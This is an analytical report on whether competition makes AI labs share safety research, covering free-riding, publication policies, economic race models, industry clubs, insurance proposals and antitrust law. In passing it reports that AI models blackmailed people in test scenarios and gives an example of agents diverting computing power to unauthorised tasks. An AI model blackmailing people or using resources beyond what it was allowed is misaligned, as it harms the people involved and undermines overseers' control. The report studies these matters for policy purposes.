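The known users of shared work vary widely in size. Astroware, a small company, based its HaloGuard classifiers on a method Anthropic published. University researchers have used Gemma Scope, which few of them could have paid to develop. But xAI, the clearest case of a rival using Petri, was a large company, so free riders are not always small. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these users saved. We don't know, for example, whether xAI would have built its own auditing tool without Petri.

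Large labs also use other people's research. Universities wrote two-thirds of the safety and reliability papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, and any lab can read them. If a university had built the tool in the example, the largest lab would have saved 10, as much as the medium-sized one.

When research lowers the cost of each request, large labs gain far more than small ones. Suppose a university publishes a way to cut the cost of a safety filter by a hundredth of a cent per request. A lab that handles a billion requests a month would save $100,000 a month, while a lab that handles a million would save $100. The small lab might save too little to justify reading the paper and changing its software.

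## Does stronger competition make labs share less?

Competition probably makes labs more secretive about safety methods that help sell their products. Its effect on their other safety research is much less clear, because competition also gives labs some reasons to publish. The important factor is competitive intensity, meaning how strongly rivals' actions threaten a lab's sales or its lead. This depends on more than the number of rivals, since two labs that want the same customers can put each other under more pressure than ten labs with separate customers.

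### Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

Publishing helps a lab recruit, since many researchers want a public record of their work and will avoid employers that don't allow one. It also earns the lab a reputation for taking safety seriously and gives it some influence over standards. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, as Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A lab whose tests the others already use should find it easier to make those tests the standard.

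A lab can also gain when its rivals are safer. Trout points out that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident, could damage the reputation of the whole industry. A lab that helps a rival avoid such an accident protects itself too, although most of the benefit goes to others.

The main commercial reason to withhold a safety method, as with a training method, is that it can improve the product. For example, a lab that can stop its AI agents from diverting computing power to unauthorised tasks can win customers until its rivals learn to do it too. This reason is much weaker for work on preventing global catastrophes, which would harm customers whichever lab they bought from. A customer who cared about that risk would be glad if the lab shared its methods.

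Labs also want to avoid bad publicity, and they can do so by not publishing tests in which their models behave badly. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed people in test scenarios, and some journalists treated this as a fault specific to Claude. But OpenAI's o3 also used blackmail in some of Anthropic's tests that summer.

Much work probably goes unpublished for more ordinary reasons than competition. Papers take time to write, and a small improvement to a known method may not be worth writing up. Other results would help attackers if published.

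In an invented example, writing up a method costs a lab 1 and brings it recruits and reputation worth 4. Keeping the method to itself brings the lab 10 in extra sales. If rivals' products are fairly different, publishing might lose the lab a fifth of those sales, leaving it 1 better off. If customers switch easily and publishing would lose it half of those sales, it would end up 2 worse off, so it keeps the method secret. But labs also compete for researchers. If that competition raises the value of the recruits and reputation from 4 to 7, the lab gains 1 by publishing even though it loses half the extra sales.

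A testing tool that brings in no sales is worth publishing in all of these cases. Stronger competition for customers should therefore reduce sharing of methods that improve products much more than sharing of tests for rare dangers.

Reputation may also matter less as competition grows. In the theory Trout surveys, reputation gives a firm less reason to make its products safe when it has more rivals or when competing products are more alike. If the same is true of publishing, a lab with more rivals would gain less from being known for its safety papers.

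### What the three leading labs do

Google DeepMind has reportedly changed its policy the most. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, and that papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months.

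Researchers also said the company had held back work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). These examples are the closest to safety research. Rivalry alone doesn't easily explain withholding the work on OpenAI's models, since Google would seem to gain from publicising a competitor's weaknesses. Google may have wanted to avoid retaliation.

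A six-month delay harms some kinds of research more than others. Anthropic released three versions of its testing tool Petri in about seven months, so a similar tool released six months late could already be out of date. A finding about how neurons work would probably still be useful after the same delay.

The policy doesn't seem to have caused a lasting fall in Google DeepMind's published safety research. The number of DeepMind papers on the Future of Life Institute's list fell only slightly in 2025, and judging by the totals, there were another 7 in the first five months of 2026. DeepMind also released the autoencoders for Gemma 3 after the embargo became public. We can't tell how much more it would have published under the old rules.

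The wider trend towards secrecy continued into 2026. In January, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies as withholding research they might once have shared. The remark concerned AI research in general, and most of the commercially valuable research that labs keep secret is presumably about making models more capable.

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported a dispute over a contract clause that barred some Google DeepMind staff in Britain from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Google told staff that it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, and it removed the post-employment restriction for new hires but not from existing contracts. The clause doesn't control which papers the company releases, but it could make it harder for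 outsiders to find out why the company held a paper back.

The evidence about OpenAI is anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left the company, wrote in July 2025 that much of its safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher said that publishing required a growing number of approvals, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. But another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI until OpenAI disbanded it, had mostly been free to publish.

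The same person said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. If so, some research reaches rivals without being published, at least when the labs' staff live in the same city and know each other. That would help OpenAI's neighbours in San Francisco much more than developers in Paris or Beijing.

Two Anthropic employees have described a more open policy. One said in late 2023 that the company published safety research even if this hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These accounts are favourable to their employer, but they fit with its decisions to release Petri and then hand it to an independent nonprofit. However, Anthropic also left security details out of its paper on misuse classifiers.

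All of this evidence comes from a handful of people, most of them anonymous and speaking in 2025 or earlier. Their accounts show that approval rules exist and that commercial considerations sometimes affect them. None of them could say how many safety results their lab had withheld, or whether the number rose when a rival caught up.

### Are labs becoming less transparent?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their flagship models. It covers 15 areas, including how the company acquired its training data, who can access the model, and how the company monitors it after release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by members of the team that compiles the index, gives an average score of 40 for 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

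Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. In 2025 the team revised its indicators for the first time and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored in the bottom half of the 13 companies. Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. If the four newcomers averaged 20, the other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers would account for roughly half of the 18-point drop.

Companies did become more secretive in some ways, however. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google was so late with its report on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers complained.

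The team concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, since companies in the same industry score anywhere from 14 to 95. This is reasonable, but the companies don't all face the same competition. IBM, which scored 95, sells mostly to businesses and isn't racing OpenAI and Google to build the most capable model. Its customers may care more about good documentation than about having the best model.

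Companies can disclose less without sharing less safety research. The index covers what a company reveals about its own model and business, including its energy use and its effects on society. A company can publish a tool that every rival uses and still disclose nothing on those subjects. In 2025, Anthropic released Petri but disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact.

Among the six companies that the team has scored in every edition, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to second to last in 2025. Yet it published more safety papers in 2025 than in 2023, by the Future of Life Institute's count.

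Reports on new models often include safety tests that other labs can learn from. For example, xAI described its version of Petri in one such report. When a company publishes its report late or not at all, its rivals go without that information.

### Evidence from other industries

A firm can pick up useful ideas from a competitor's research, but it can also lose customers to the competitor because of that research. The two effects are hard to separate because firms with similar technology often sell similar products. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen found a way to separate them in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013).

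They measured how close American firms were to each other in two ways. Two firms were close in technology if they held patents in the same fields, and close in the market if they made their sales in the same industries. IBM and Intel, for instance, did similar research but sold mostly different products, whereas IBM and Apple both sold computers. For each firm i, the economists then added up other firms' research twice:

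Pool of ideas = Σ T_ij R_j

Pool of rivalry = Σ M_ij R_j

Here R_j is the research that firm j has accumulated, T_ij is how close firms i and j are in technology, and M_ij is how close they are in the market. To separate cause from effect, the study used changes in federal and state tax credits for research. When a new tax credit leads firm j to do more research, the increase doesn't depend on how well firm i is doing, so any later change at firm i is more likely to be a result of that research.

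Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found that a firm's market value rose when firms with similar technology did more research and fell when its product-market rivals did more. The gain was larger overall. They estimated that research returned about 55% to society and 21% to the firm that paid for it. Small firms' research benefited others less, because those firms tended to work in technical niches. In an update with data up to 2015, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) put the ratio of social to private returns at about four to one and found that spillovers were as large as in the 1980s.

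These studies show why a firm might want to choose who sees its research, though they cover research of all kinds and don't show that firms share less when competition is stronger. A firm may lose a lot when a direct competitor learns from its research, but it loses little when a firm in another market does. The leading AI labs have similar technology and products, so each could gain a lot from the others' ideas but also lose a lot by giving away its own.

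Researchers have studied whether competition affects how much firms do to prevent harm from pollution. Farber and Martin (1986) found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in controls such as treating wastewater and recycling toxic chemicals. Trout cites Simon and Prince (2016) as contradicting them, but Simon and Prince studied toxic releases, which a factory can reduce simply by producing less. Both findings could be right if competition reduces each factory's output, and therefore its releases, without leading anyone to invest in cleaner methods.

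Competition could also reduce safety by lowering profits. Trout cites studies in which firms with low operating margins had less safe products or more injuries at work. A lab struggling to survive might similarly cut research that won't pay off for years, and then have less to share. This is a bigger danger for a small developer than for Google.

The closest parallel to sharing between labs is sharing between self-driving car companies. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who work with crash and near-crash records at these companies. They wanted to know why the companies rarely share these records, even though sharing could make every company's cars safer. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as private and as a competitive edge for their company. The data also took a lot of work to prepare and could be hard to share even between teams in the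 same company.

Twelve interviews can reveal a motive but can't show how strong it is, and the study didn't compare more competitive markets with less competitive ones. Safety is also a much larger part of the product for a self-driving car than for a chatbot, since regulators can keep an unsafe car off the road and passengers worry about crashes. The comparison with self-driving cars therefore works best for everyday faults that AI customers notice, such as an agent that deletes files, and less well for tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

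### What recent models of AI competition say about sharing

In five economic models of competition between AI developers, all published in 2026, firms do not decide whether to share safety research with a rival. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much firms spend on safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between safety and speed. Gan concentrates on speed, as do Fudenberg and Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) looks at when firms release their AI models.

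| Model | What firms choose | What competition does | How safety knowledge spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | Spending on safety data | Firms that buy AI generally spend more than is best for the industry's profits | From an AI provider to its customers |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed or safety | More firms means more speed and less safety | Not included |
| Gan | Speed, with safety effort fixed | More labs usually means a faster race | Not included |
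| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Speed | Depends on the level of danger | Safety improves at a fixed rate for everyone |
| Choi and colleagues | When to release | Can make release too early or too late | One firm's release reveals risks to the other |

Tsoy's model has one AI provider and several competing firms that use its model, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The agencies pay for the chatbot's mistakes, and both they and the provider can collect more data for safety training. If the provider collects n examples and an agency collects k of its own, the agency's chatbot is as safe as if it had been trained on

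k + n^ρ

examples from the agency's own business. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because general data is less useful than the agency's own. Each agency has a total it wants to reach, and collects just enough to make up the difference. If the total is 1,000 and the provider's data is worth 600, the agency collects 400. If the provider's data becomes worth 900, the agency collects only 100, and its chatbot is no safer than before. Shared safety data saves the agencies money, but it makes their chatbots safer only once it is worth more than the 1,000 they wanted anyway.

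The provider may collect too little data because it can't charge for the full benefit to its customers. In one case of the model, customers pay a flat fee and still collect some data themselves. If the provider gets half the gains from each deal and ρ is one half, it collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profits.

Competition pushes the agencies the other way. If consumers' gains count as well as profits, the agencies spend too much when there are many competitors with similar products, just as the firms in Daughety and Reinganum's review do. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

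In Gan's model, each of three labs gets the full benefit of moving faster but counts only a third of the danger this adds. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the labs spend half their computing power on research that makes AI more capable. At that speed, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common limit on all three, set to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. The risk from racing is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five.

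These are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan sets competition at the strength that makes three labs choose to spend half their computing power on research, so the model isn't evidence that real labs are under that much pressure.

Shared safety research would presumably make each lab's own safety work more productive. Gan calculates that if safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would speed up in response, so it would fall only to 66%. The speedup cancels about a quarter of the gain, so sharing is still well worth doing.

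Gan also finds that the race would slow to the coordinated pace if every lab immediately published its capability research, because no lab could get ahead. Publication delays weaken this effect. In the model, a six-month head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.6. The result doesn't apply to safety research, and Gan warns that publishing the two kinds of findings has different effects.

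Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. A catastrophe would hit every firm, including those that had dropped out, so a firm may keep racing even when it expects a bad result. If one firm credibly promises to slow down, its rivals should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. But in Gan's model, when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, the industry gets only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

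Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but can make it safer if there are few firms. Sharing a testing tool saves labs money, which slightly increases their resources. By this reasoning, the saving would be more likely to reduce risk in an industry with three leading labs than in one with ten.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster progress in safety makes it easier for two firms to hold back from racing. They race if the danger is low and don't keep racing if it is high, while either outcome is possible at levels in between. Restraint is harder if the firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since one could build a lead before the other noticed. Firms could therefore have good reason to be open about what their models can do, whether or not they share safety methods.

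Choi and colleagues come closest to modeling shared safety knowledge. In their model, two firms have similar technology, so if one releases its product and it turns out to be dangerous, the other learns that its own may be dangerous too. Each firm can release now and win a larger share of the market, or wait, test more and see what happens to its rival. When tests are accurate, a firm has little to learn from its rival's experience, and both may release too early to get ahead. When tests are poor, both may hold back, hoping the other will take the risk, even if they would earn more in total by releasing immediately.

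Labs that shared tests would presumably have more accurate ones. In the model, greater accuracy can make a premature race more or less likely, depending on how accurate the tests already are. Labs would still learn more about their products from better tests, but they might not choose release dates more carefully.

### Separating competition from everything else

There are too few leading labs to learn how competition affects sharing by comparing them. Anthropic is younger than Google DeepMind, is not part of a larger company and was founded largely out of concern about AI risks. If it shares more than Google DeepMind does, any of these differences could be the reason.

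Following one lab over time doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because other things changed too. Since 2023, the leading labs have faced stronger rivals, but they have also hired many more people and earned much more from their products. Their models have become more dangerous, which gives labs a legitimate reason to publish less about some subjects. A lab that hires more safety researchers may also publish more papers even if it withholds a growing share of its results.

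Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen could separate the effects of knowledge spillovers from those of product competition because they had data on hundreds of firms, many of which worked on similar technology but sold different products. The leading AI labs have similar technology and similar products, so the two effects would be hard to separate with the same method.

A better approach would be to compare projects within the same lab. An independent researcher could ask each lab for a confidential list of its completed safety projects, including unpublished ones. Experts who didn't know which projects had been published would rate how much each would help a rival's product. A method that makes a model follow instructions better would score high, and a filter that blocks weapons information would score low. The researcher would then see how the lab's publication of high- and low-scoring projects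 changed after a rival released a model that took many of its customers.

Suppose the lab published 60% of its commercially useful safety projects in the year before the rival's release and 40% in the year after, while the share for its other safety projects fell from 50% to 45%. The drop was 15 percentage points larger for the commercially useful projects. The lab's size, age and mission are unlikely to explain this difference, because they were the same for both groups of projects.

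The researcher should include only projects the lab began before the rival's release, because a lab under pressure might also start different kinds of work. The researcher should also record how long each paper took to come out, since a six-month embargo delays papers without reducing their number. A change in sharing after one release at one lab could be a coincidence, so the researcher would need to look at several releases and several labs.

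This comparison would miss any effect that competition has on all of a lab's safety research equally. For example, if rivals' offers to its staff led a lab to let everyone publish more, both figures would rise and the gap between them wouldn't change. To detect such an effect, the researcher could compare labs that lost many safety researchers to rivals with labs that lost few. The labs presumably have most of the necessary records, but it would be hard to persuade them to show an outsider what they decided not to publish.

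## Which arrangements could pay for shared safety research, and are they legal?

Labs, governments and insurers could pay for safety research that several labs use. Five arrangements differ in who pays, who may use the results, and what stops labs from using them without contributing.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may use the results | What limits free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary release | The lab that did the work | Anyone | Nothing |
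| Industry club | The members | Members, unless they decide to publish | Outsiders get nothing, but a member can still contribute little |
| Standards body | Mostly the companies it oversees | Anyone, if it publishes its tests | Compulsory membership, if a law requires it |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Anyone, if the government publishes the work | Taxes, though foreign users don't pay them |
| Mandatory insurance | Developers, through their premiums | Insured developers, and others if the insurer publishes | A law that makes developers buy cover |

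The simplest arrangement is voluntary release. Anthropic developed Petri, gave it away and later handed it to a nonprofit, without needing a rival's agreement. But a lab will release only what it had its own reasons to build, and it can stop at any time. Other arrangements can pay for work that no single lab would do, but some bring competitors together, which can raise antitrust problems.

### The Frontier Model Forum

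The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting a model's training data
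- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, and the people behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Most of this list is information about dangers. It clearly covers a prompt that defeats several companies' safeguards, but not a cheaper way to train sparse autoencoders.

Members may still use what they receive for research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including safety evaluations, safety research and producing training data to fix known weaknesses. All nine concern safety or security, so a member may not use a rival's warning to make its own products more capable. This should make members more willing to share if they trust each other to obey the rule.

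In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or hacking that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. These datasets are much closer to shared research than attack warnings are.

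The update doesn't report how much members shared, which of them contributed, or what they changed as a result. Felstead notes that very few details of the arrangement are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether some members receive information but seldom provide any. The club keeps outsiders from free-riding, but the Forum's public descriptions mention no minimum contribution, so it may do little to stop its own members from free-riding.

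Free-riding is probably less of a problem for warnings than for methods. A lab that finds a jailbreak can describe it to the others in minutes and hope for a warning in return. Documenting a training method takes far more work, and a rival might gain more from the method than from a warning.

The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, possibly including xAI or Mistral. It also wants to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish, which could include the harmful questions used to train a misuse classifier. A club is well suited to distributing such tools.

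The Forum pays for research more directly through its AI Safety Fund, which supports independent researchers. It announced the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. Contributing companies split the cost, and anyone can use what the researchers publish. But the initial sum was small. In the earlier illustration, one full set of autoencoders for a $100 million model cost $15 million.

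### A standards body without a government

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money for skilled staff and the computing that large-scale tests need, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

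The three companies had wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies then decided to go ahead on their own and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). By early December 2026, there was no reliable report that the authority had launched.

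李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of the plan. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how labs should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. If the authority only writes standards, it could save labs some of the fixed cost of designing tests, but each lab would still pay to run them.

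The model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms and charges them fees. FINRA can do this because federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. The planned AI authority has no such law, so a developer could refuse to pay and still use any standards it published. Meta, at least, seems likely to stay out, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

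The accord that six companies signed at the White House doesn't solve this problem, because it is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### Government institutes

Governments can pay for public goods through taxes, so they don't have to persuade each user to contribute. British taxpayers, for example, helped pay for the software Petri is built on, which two American companies now use. The British government may still think this worthwhile, since people in Britain use American models. But a government that counts only the benefit to its own citizens will spend too little on research that helps the whole world.

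In 2023, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for the American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These sums cover different periods and are not current annual budgets, so they give only a rough idea of the difference in scale. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt whether the American centre has the money or expertise to examine increasingly complex models.

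Public institutes can also fund other people's research. In July 2025, the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for work on keeping advanced AI under control, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its partners. These grants suit exploratory research that may not improve any product for years, the kind of research for which the case for a shortage is strongest. They are less useful for work that needs access to a closed model's activations, unless the lab that owns the model cooperates.

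### Trout's insurance proposal

Insurers have a financial reason to pay for safety research because they pay for accidents. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) compares AI developers to neighbours at risk of fire. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses around it, but the owner gets only part of the benefit. A company that insures the whole neighbourhood gets much more of it.

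Suppose a research project costs 12 and would reduce each of five labs' expected claims by 4. Neither a single lab nor an insurer that covered only one lab would pay for it. An insurer that covered all five would save 20, so it would pay. Trout (2024) points out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that competing insurers would face the same free-rider problem as the labs. But they would probably have to pool their resources to offer such large cover, and pooling would remove the problem.

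Trout would prefer the labs to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its policyholders own. Each lab would pay a premium based on its riskiness and level of activity, and no single lab would control the board. The mutual would fund safety research and coordinate good practice. If the labs didn't set one up, the government could require them to carry insurance against catastrophes and make insurers provide it jointly.

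Trout would also bar labs from meeting the requirement with a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already use captives. In the example, a captive would save 4 by paying for the project, so it would have no more reason to pay than the lab itself.

Car insurance is a good precedent for funding research. American car insurers compete for customers but together fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. This suggests that a single insurer may not be necessary to fund shared research. Trout credits insurers' work on crash ratings and their lobbying for airbags with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Better roads, seat belts and drink-driving laws also contributed, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to insurers.

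The nuclear industry is a better precedent for making companies share what they know. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which accredits operators, organises peer inspections and pools incident data. Companies that insure through the industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must join INPO. Good results also lower their premiums, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Serious incidents have since become much rarer, although government regulators also tightened their rules after the accident.

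However, INPO's main work is inspection and training, so its success doesn't show that a mutual would fund much new research. Nuclear operators also had less to lose by sharing. In 1979, most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Florida run its reactors better. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, often sell to the same customers.

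Insurance payouts are also capped, and a catastrophe may cost more than the cap. Suppose a project reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. It is worth $1 billion to society, but a mutual that would pay out at most $5 billion saves only $50 million on average. The mutual would therefore turn down the project at a price of $100 million, a tenth of its value to society.

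A mutual might also find it cheaper to reduce its members' legal liability than to reduce harm. Trout describes this happening in cyber insurance. After some attacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked companies, so that the findings could not become evidence of negligence. Trout proposes requiring companies to disclose more and making them liable for certain catastrophes even if they were not negligent.

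Skeptics also doubt that insurers can price AI catastrophes, which have no claims history. Trout replies that nuclear insurers managed with very little data. In the 1970s, they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. But reactors changed slowly, whereas a lab may replace its best model several times a year. The mutual would have to keep testing new models, which would at least give it a reason to pay for better tests.

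### What American antitrust law allows

Most of the leading labs are American, so American antitrust law is the main legal constraint on joint work. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements with each other that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab that publishes a tool on its own makes no agreement with a competitor, so it faces little legal risk under Section 1.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight, agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without examining their actual effects. Courts judge most other agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

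A joint project to build a safety test would normally come under the rule of reason. It could have a good defence, because it avoids duplicated costs and leaves each lab free to set its own prices and release dates. But labs can't rely on safety alone to justify an agreement that suppresses competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

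The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will use the rule of reason for joint ventures that qualify (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). These can include experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. The act also limits damages if the partners have notified the government of the venture. A company that breaks antitrust law normally owes three times the damage it caused, so for $10 million in damage, the act would reduce the bill from $30 million to $10 million, plus legal fees.

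The closest precedent for sharing warnings about attacks is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law. They said that companies were unlikely to break the law by sharing technical information about threats, such as the signs of an attack or ways to defend against it. This reassurance doesn't cover information about prices, output, customers or business plans. In 2015, Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some AI safety research, but thinks Congress should say so explicitly.

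Taken together, these rules give a rough ranking of what labs can do.

| Activity | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| One lab publishes a method | Little risk, since there is no agreement |
| Labs warn each other about jailbreaks | Low risk, by analogy with the 2014 statement |
| Labs build a safety test together | Rule of reason, possibly with limited damages |
| Labs exchange training plans or release dates | Higher risk, because they could use the information to coordinate |
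| Labs agree to release no model that fails a shared test | Uncertain, because the agreement could limit output |
| Labs agree to slow development | Highest risk, and possibly illegal per se |

A standards body could do several of these things at once. The legal risk would be fairly low if it published a test and let each lab decide how to use it. But if its members also agreed to delay any model that failed, a court might treat that agreement as a limit on output. Labs could reduce the risk by keeping decisions about the test separate from decisions about release, but the test may do less for safety if no lab has to pass it.

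### The antitrust dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and his proposal included a limited antitrust exemption so that labs could work together more closely on safety. Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Ferguson suspected that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes him as doubting the companies' sincerity.

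The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who leads its antitrust division, said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any lab with a concern and said none had asked.

In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This is a much bigger request than permission to share research.

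Two former Biden administration officials also rejected an exemption, according to Mondaq. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said that existing laws apply to AI and can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work, so labs need no exemption for it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists how the law should treat competitors who coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the government to issue guidance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

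Much of the dispute concerns agreements to slow development, and the legal case for sharing research is far less controversial. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement between labs to slow down with an agreement to invest jointly in safety while each lab sets its own timetable. A court would look at the second much more favourably. The research act does not cover a slowdown, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow temporary pauses when a lab discovers a specific danger.

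By the end of November, Amodei was asking for government rules as well as cooperation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports a proposal for Congress to require risk assessments and audits, and to let the government block the training or release of a model. If the law sets the limits, labs don't need to agree on them among themselves, which avoids most of the antitrust problem.

Legal uncertainty could still discourage research that is probably lawful. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models in their 2025 exchange because they feared regulators. That is a guess, and the companies had other reasons to keep unreleased models from each other. The Frontier Model Forum's members have shared sensitive information since 2025 without an exemption, so existing law evidently doesn't prevent all cooperation.

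The Justice Department and the FTC could reassure labs with guidance on what they intend to prosecute, but customers and competitors could still sue. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Chairman Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more willing to issue new guidance than the "moat-digging" remark suggests. For a specific project, such as a jointly owned testing tool, labs could ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which it gives its view of their plans.

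### Would shared standards protect the largest labs?

Even a lawful standard could hurt smaller developers. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies setting them. Cohere competes with those companies, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

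David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a related point about Amodei's plan. He called the required safety measures "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If a standard required $5 million of tests and audits a year, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a startup with $20 million would spend 25%.

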